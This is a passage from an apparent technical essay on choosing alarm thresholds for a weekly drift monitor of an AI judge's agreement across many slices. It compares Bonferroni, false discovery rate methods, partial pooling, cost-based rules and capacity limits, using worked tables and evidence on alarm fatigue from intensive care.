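He rejects both, arguing that nature follows regular laws, so real observations are not random numbers, and that scientists who refuse to follow leads that may turn out wrong will miss important findings. He also points out that a true null hypothesis tested at 0.05 has a 5% chance of rejection however many hypotheses a researcher tests.

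The Bonferroni correction does not depend on the first presumption. As Frane says in reply to Rothman, its guarantee holds even if only some of the null hypotheses are true. The universal null is also quite plausible in a drift monitor. If nobody has changed the judge since last week, its scores on anchor items can't have drifted in any slice, apart from rerun noise.

The second presumption is about costs. One doubtful association in a medical study may well deserve a second look, but 25 false alarms a week could occupy a whole team. Greenland and Hofman (2019), in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, call it "wildly impractical" to skip formal adjustment in large-scale searches. Geneticists learned this from experience. According to Pawitan and Sjölander, researchers spent roughly two decades testing individual candidate genes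 for complex diseases, and few of their findings replicated. When studies began to test millions of variants at once, geneticists accepted a Bonferroni threshold of 0.00000005, although they knew it would miss many real effects.

Rothman's point about a single hypothesis is correct, and it matters for what a team claims. Rubin notes that familywise correction suits a joint claim such as "H1 or H2", which researchers don't always make. "At least one slice has degraded" is a joint claim, but "slice 12 has degraded" is a claim about a single slice. A team that only makes claims about single slices still has to spend time on all the investigations.

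### Null hypotheses that are never exactly true

Gelman and colleagues assume that real effects are almost never exactly zero. If so, a false alarm in the strict sense hardly ever occurs. They worry instead about getting the sign of an effect wrong or badly misjudging its size.

A tolerance largely answers this objection. The null hypothesis that agreement has not fallen by more than 0.02 can be true of a judge that has changed slightly. Even with no tolerance, the null hypothesis in the running example is that agreement is *at least* 0.85, which would be true of about half the slices if agreement rose slightly in some and fell slightly in about as many others.

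Gelman and colleagues anticipate the objection that effects may be nearly zero, and reply that their data on mathematics scores in US states clearly reject that hypothesis too. Their reply is convincing for states, which differ a lot, but not for 500 slices scored by a judge that nobody has updated. They accept that true zeros can make sense in genetics, and that a Bonferroni correction "may not be such a bad idea" in a study of sex ratios, where real differences are tiny.

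Their own simulation also shows that uncorrected tests can mislead when no null hypothesis is exactly true. They simulated coaching programmes in eight schools whose true effects varied much less than the sampling error. Of all the comparisons between schools, 7% were statistically significant, and only 63% of those had the right sign. At least one comparison was significant in 47% of runs.

### Partial pooling

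Their alternative to correction is *partial pooling*, which moves each slice's estimate towards the average of all slices. Noisy estimates move furthest:

$$\hat\theta_i = w_i\,y_i + (1-w_i)\,\mu, \qquad w_i = \frac{\sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + s_i^2}.$$

Here $y_i$ is the agreement observed in slice *i*, $s_i$ is its standard error, $\mu$ is the average over all slices, and $\sigma_\theta$ is the standard deviation of *true* agreement between slices. In the simulation of eight schools, pooling reduced the share of significant comparisons from 7% to 0.5%, and 89% of the comparisons that were significant after pooling had the right sign. The share of runs with at least one significant comparison fell from 47% to 5%.

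Suppose agreement has fallen to 0.75 in 5 of the 500 slices and is still 0.85 in the others. The standard deviation $\sigma_\theta$ is then about 0.01. Three slices of different sizes each have an observed agreement of 0.75, and we pool them towards 0.85.

| Labels | Standard error | Weight on the slice's own data | Pooled estimate | Probability that the slice has fallen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.056 | 0.03 | 0.847 | 4% |
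| 200 | 0.025 | 0.14 | 0.836 | 90% |
| 2,000 | 0.008 | 0.61 | 0.789 | above 99% |

Pooling treats the smallest slice sensibly, because 30 matches out of 40 could easily be chance. But the pooled estimate for the middle slice is only slightly below the baseline, even though that slice has a 90% chance of being one of the five that fell to 0.75. The last column comes from a model built on the fact that there are two kinds of slice. The pooling formula assumes that true agreement follows a normal distribution, in which a fall of ten standard deviations practically never happens, so it attributes most of the drop to noise. This is a serious weakness in a monitor meant to find the few slices that have changed. A distribution with heavier tails reduces the problem, and Gelman and colleagues use one in their reanalysis of the sex-ratio study.

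Steenland, Bray and colleagues (2000), in *Empirical Bayes Adjustments for Multiple Results in Hypothesis-generating or Surveillance Studies*, applied partial pooling to a task much like slice monitoring. They looked for unusual cancer rates among manual workers in the Nordic countries, and each lead is expensive to follow up. They estimated the variance of the true effects by subtracting the average sampling variance from the observed variance. Pooling reduced the number of significant results from 138 to 95 out of 642 for men and from 37 to 13 out of 373 for women, but nobody knows which of the lost results were real. The estimated risk of liver cancer among chimney sweeps fell from 2.2 times the expected rate to 1.1. Pleural cancer among plumbers, a known association, remained significant but fell from 3.2 times to 2.0.

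Gelman and colleagues claim that pooling does not reduce power in the way that many corrections do, but their results are mixed. Pooling produced more confident claims about the US states than FDR-corrected tests did. But when they doubled the spread of the true effects in the school simulation, 12% of uncorrected comparisons were significant, and 86% of those had the right sign. With pooling, 3% were significant, and 96% of those had the right sign. Pooling therefore yielded less than a third as many significant differences with the right sign as uncorrected testing.

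Pooling also requires slices that are similar enough to share one average. Steenland and colleagues warn against pooling exposures known to cause a disease with others that are not. By the same reasoning, a team that has just edited the judge's prompt for legal questions should pool the legal slices separately. Gelman and colleagues add that groups defined by several overlapping categories need a more structured model and further research. This applies to the 50 task types crossed with 10 user groups.

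### When an investigation is worth its cost

Neither pooling nor correction takes the costs into account. Let $q$ be the probability that a slice has degraded, given this week's data. Investigating a healthy slice wastes $C_F$. Leaving a degraded slice until next week causes an extra loss of $C_M$. An investigation is worth its cost if the expected loss from waiting is greater than the expected waste:

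$$q\,C_M > (1-q)\,C_F, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}.$$

If missing real drift is 50 times as bad as a needless check, the team should investigate any slice whose probability of drift is above 1/51, or about 2%. That includes a slice that is 98% likely to be healthy.

To apply the rule, the team needs $q$ for each slice. In the running example with 200 labels per slice, suppose that 5 of the 500 slices have fallen to 0.80. The team can use the binomial distribution to calculate how many drifted slices and how many other slices to expect at any number of matches.

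| Matches out of 200 | Healthy slices expected | Degraded slices expected | Probability of drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 163 | 14.5 | 0.31 | 2% |
| 161 | 8.0 | 0.35 | 4% |
| 155 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 26% |
| 149 | 0.019 | 0.055 | 74% |

The probability of drift first exceeds the cutoff at 163 matches, so the cost rule is even more lenient than an uncorrected test at 0.05, which requires 161. The next table compares the rules, with costs measured in needless checks.

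| Rule | False alarms a week | Degraded slices missed | Expected weekly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate nothing | 0 | 5 | 250 |
| Bonferroni (149 or fewer) | 0.04 | 4.8 | 241 |
| Uncorrected (161 or fewer) | 25 | 2.0 | 125 |
| Cost rule (163 or fewer) | 50 | 1.4 | 118 |
| Investigate everything | 495 | 0 | 495 |

With these costs, Bonferroni is barely better than having no monitor. Greenland and Hofman say it makes sense only if real effects are very rare and false positives cost vastly more than misses, so that power of a few percent is acceptable. Here, Bonferroni triggers an investigation at 149 matches but not at 150, where the probability of drift is 67%. That cutoff would be right only if a needless check cost two to three times as much as a miss.

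The cost rule depends on the share of slices that have degraded, not on the number of slices. If that share were 0.1% instead of 1%, the 2% cutoff would require 156 matches or fewer, and false alarms would fall to about 2.6 a week. A team therefore needs a record of past investigations to estimate how common drift is. It also needs a cost ratio, which can be hard to agree on. *Detection of Two-Way Outliers in Multivariate Data and Application to Cheating Detection* (2019), on exam cheating, argues that a limit on the probability of a false accusation is much easier to set. Since the cost ratio and this limit determine each other, a team can choose one and check whether the other seems reasonable.

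### One alarm and the average alarm

The *local false discovery rate* is the probability that a slice with a particular result is healthy. At 161 matches it is 96%. Xiang, Soloff and Fithian (2025), in *A frequentist local false discovery rate*, define it as the share of true null hypotheses among results with exactly the same value, much as in the table of matches. They also prove that a cutoff on this rate gives the lowest expected cost of any rule that judges each slice by its own result alone.

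The ordinary FDR averages over all alarms, so it can be low even when some alarms are very weak. Suppose 19 alarms each have a 1% chance of being false and a twentieth has an 81% chance. The average is 5%, but the twentieth alarm is probably false. Soloff, Xiang and Fithian (2022) found this pattern in *The edge of discovery* when they repeated Benjamini and Hochberg's simulations. In some settings with the FDR controlled at 5%, the alarm with the largest p-value was false more than 30% of the time.

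The same mistake is easy to make with *q-values*, which many statistics packages report. A slice's q-value is the lowest FDR level at which the procedure would flag it, so it describes all results at least that extreme. In one simulation, Xiang and colleagues ran 3,000 tests, 5% of which had a real effect of two standard errors. Under that model, 14% of results at least as extreme as three standard errors are false alarms, but 26% of results at exactly three standard errors are.

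Soloff and colleagues propose a procedure that considers each additional alarm separately. In the earlier example with ten slices, Benjamini-Hochberg flagged four. Raising the cutoff from the second p-value, 0.004, to the third, 0.011, adds one alarm and 10 × 0.007 = 0.07 expected false alarms. The fourth alarm also adds 0.07. With a limit of 0.05 per additional alarm, the procedure therefore stops after two. If the tests are independent, the last alarm then has at most a 5% chance of being false.

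The 2% cutoff is thus a much looser standard than a conventional 5% FDR. Under the cost rule, about 93% of alarms are false, and a single alarm can be 98% likely to be false. Soloff and colleagues note that a team for which one false lead cancels the benefit of 19 real finds would only break even on a list with a 5% FDR. If misses do great harm, a 5% FDR is far too strict.

But you can't tell from one week's p-values where the local false discovery rate reaches 98%, because around that cutoff degraded slices add only about 2% to the number of healthy ones, far less than the chance variation from week to week. This is another reason to keep records of past investigations.

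### Alarm fatigue in intensive care

The cost rule assumes that people investigate the fiftieth false alarm as carefully as the first. The measured evidence on this comes from hospital intensive care. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* reports that fewer than 23% of intensive-care alarms require action, and describes *alarm fatigue*, in which staff become desensitised and respond late, inadequately or not at all. A review, *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reports that more than half of nurses disable or silence alarms.

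*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* found that intensive-care nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before their hospital introduced a manual on alarm management and to 46.9% afterwards. An effective response meant checking the alarm and then either dealing with its cause or informing a doctor. Nurses silenced, ignored or switched off the other alarms without investigating, or responded late. The study tested a manual rather than a reduction in false alarms, so it does not show how much false alarms contributed to the poor responses.

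A survey of nurses in children's and newborn units, *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units*, comes closer to that question. The mean fatigue score was 27.6 among nurses who said under 30% of alarms needed no action, and 35.4 among those who put the share above 70%. But nurses reported their own fatigue, and tired nurses may also judge more alarms to be pointless. Alarms that need no action aren't always false, either. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* defines a nonactionable alarm as one that correctly identifies the patient's condition but requires no intervention. In drift monitoring, the equivalent would be a real fall in reward that is too small to matter.

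Intensive-care alarms interrupt people all day and need a response within minutes, so the response rates may not carry over to a weekly list of slices. The evidence is still a good reason not to send a team more alarms than it can handle. The cost rule raises about 54 alarms a week, of which 3.6 are real. If the team handled only 39% of its alarms properly, it would find about 1.4 of the five degraded slices.

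### Ten investigations a week

A team with time for ten investigations a week can rank the slices and investigate the top ten, so it doesn't need a significance threshold to decide how many to flag. In the running example, the ten slices with the fewest matches include about two of the five degraded ones. The expected weekly loss is equivalent to about 158 needless checks, which is more than under the cost rule but far less than under Bonferroni.

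The ranking also shows whether the team is too small. The eleventh slice would typically have about 159 matches and an 8% probability of drift. Investigating it would prevent an expected 0.08 × 50 = 4 needless checks, which is several times the work of investigating it. With these figures, the team should make time to investigate more than ten slices.

The choice of ranking matters when slices differ in size. Ranking by observed agreement puts small slices at the top, because their results vary most by chance. Ranking by p-value favours large slices with trivial falls. For example, a fall from 0.85 to 0.84 with 20,000 labels has a p-value of about 0.00004, while a fall from 0.85 to 0.77 with 200 labels is eight times as large but has a p-value of about 0.002. *Invidious Comparisons* (2020), a study of ranking and selection, considers two better measures, the estimated effect after pooling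 and the probability that the true effect lies beyond a chosen limit. For a drift monitor, that limit could be the tolerance.

If missing drift is worse in some slices than in others, the team should multiply each slice's probability of drift by the loss from missing it. A medical slice with an 8% probability and a loss of 200 has an expected loss of 16. A casual chat slice with a 60% probability and a loss of 5 has an expected loss of 3, so the medical slice takes priority.

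*Invidious Comparisons* also adds an FDR limit to the capacity limit, which can leave places on the list empty. That might suit a team with other work in quiet weeks. In the running example, though, eight of the ten slices on the list are healthy, so a 5% limit would remove nearly all ten.

### Weights for high-stakes slices

A team that must keep an FDR guarantee can still give some slices priority. *Weighted Benjamini-Hochberg* assigns each slice a weight $w_i$, with an average weight of 1. It divides each slice's p-value by that slice's weight and runs the usual procedure on the results. A slice with a weight of 6 gets a p-value threshold six times as high as that of a slice with a weight of 1.

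The only change to the earlier proof for Benjamini-Hochberg is that a healthy slice contributes at most $\alpha w_i/m$ to the FDR instead of $\alpha/m$. The weights add up to $m$, so the total is still at most $\alpha$ if the tests are independent.

Suppose 50 of the 500 slices concern medical or legal advice and each get a weight of 6. The other 450 then each get a weight of 200/450, or about 0.44. In a week when only one slice has a small p-value, the thresholds compare as follows.

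| Slices | Weight | Threshold for a single alarm | Power against a fall to 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, unweighted | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.46 |
| High-stakes | 6 | 0.0006 | 0.65 |
| Other | 0.44 | 0.000044 | 0.40 |

Each high-stakes slice gains much more power than each of the others loses, but there are nine times as many of the others. If drift is equally likely everywhere, the monitor detects slightly fewer degraded slices in total, so the weights make sense only if missing drift does more harm in the high-stakes slices. The team must set the weights before it sees the week's results, as with the order of tests in alpha-investing.

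### Testing broad groups before their subgroups

Another way to set priorities is to test broad groups first and examine subgroups only where a broad test raises an alarm. Suppose the team divides its 20,000 weekly labels equally among the 50 task types, 400 each, and tests the task types with a Bonferroni correction. When a task type raises an alarm, people label 400 new answers for each of its ten user groups, and the team tests each group at a level of 0.005. Each follow-up of ten tests has at most a 5% chance of any false alarm.

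This two-stage approach works well if a whole task type degrades. When agreement on legal questions falls to 0.80 for all users, the first test has a 0.33 probability of detecting the drop each week. The follow-up then detects each affected user group with a probability of about 0.52, compared with 0.001 when the team spreads its labels over all 500 slices.

But the first, broad test may miss a local drift. If agreement on legal questions falls to 0.55 for new users only, agreement for the whole task type falls to 0.82. The broad test detects this in about 7% of weeks, while a direct Bonferroni test on the slice's own 40 labels would detect it in about 68%. The broad tests can also miss changes that offset each other within a task type, or a moderate drift in one user group across all 50 types. Separate tests by user group would catch the drift across task types but not the one confined to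 new users' legal questions.

Evidence for Action, a US programme that funds research on health equity, argues that researchers studying small population subgroups should often test for a difference directly if they have good reason to expect one, because starting with a joint test only makes it harder to find. A monitoring team could similarly reserve some labels each week for direct tests on slices where it has a specific reason to expect a problem, such as a recent prompt edit or a run of user complaints.
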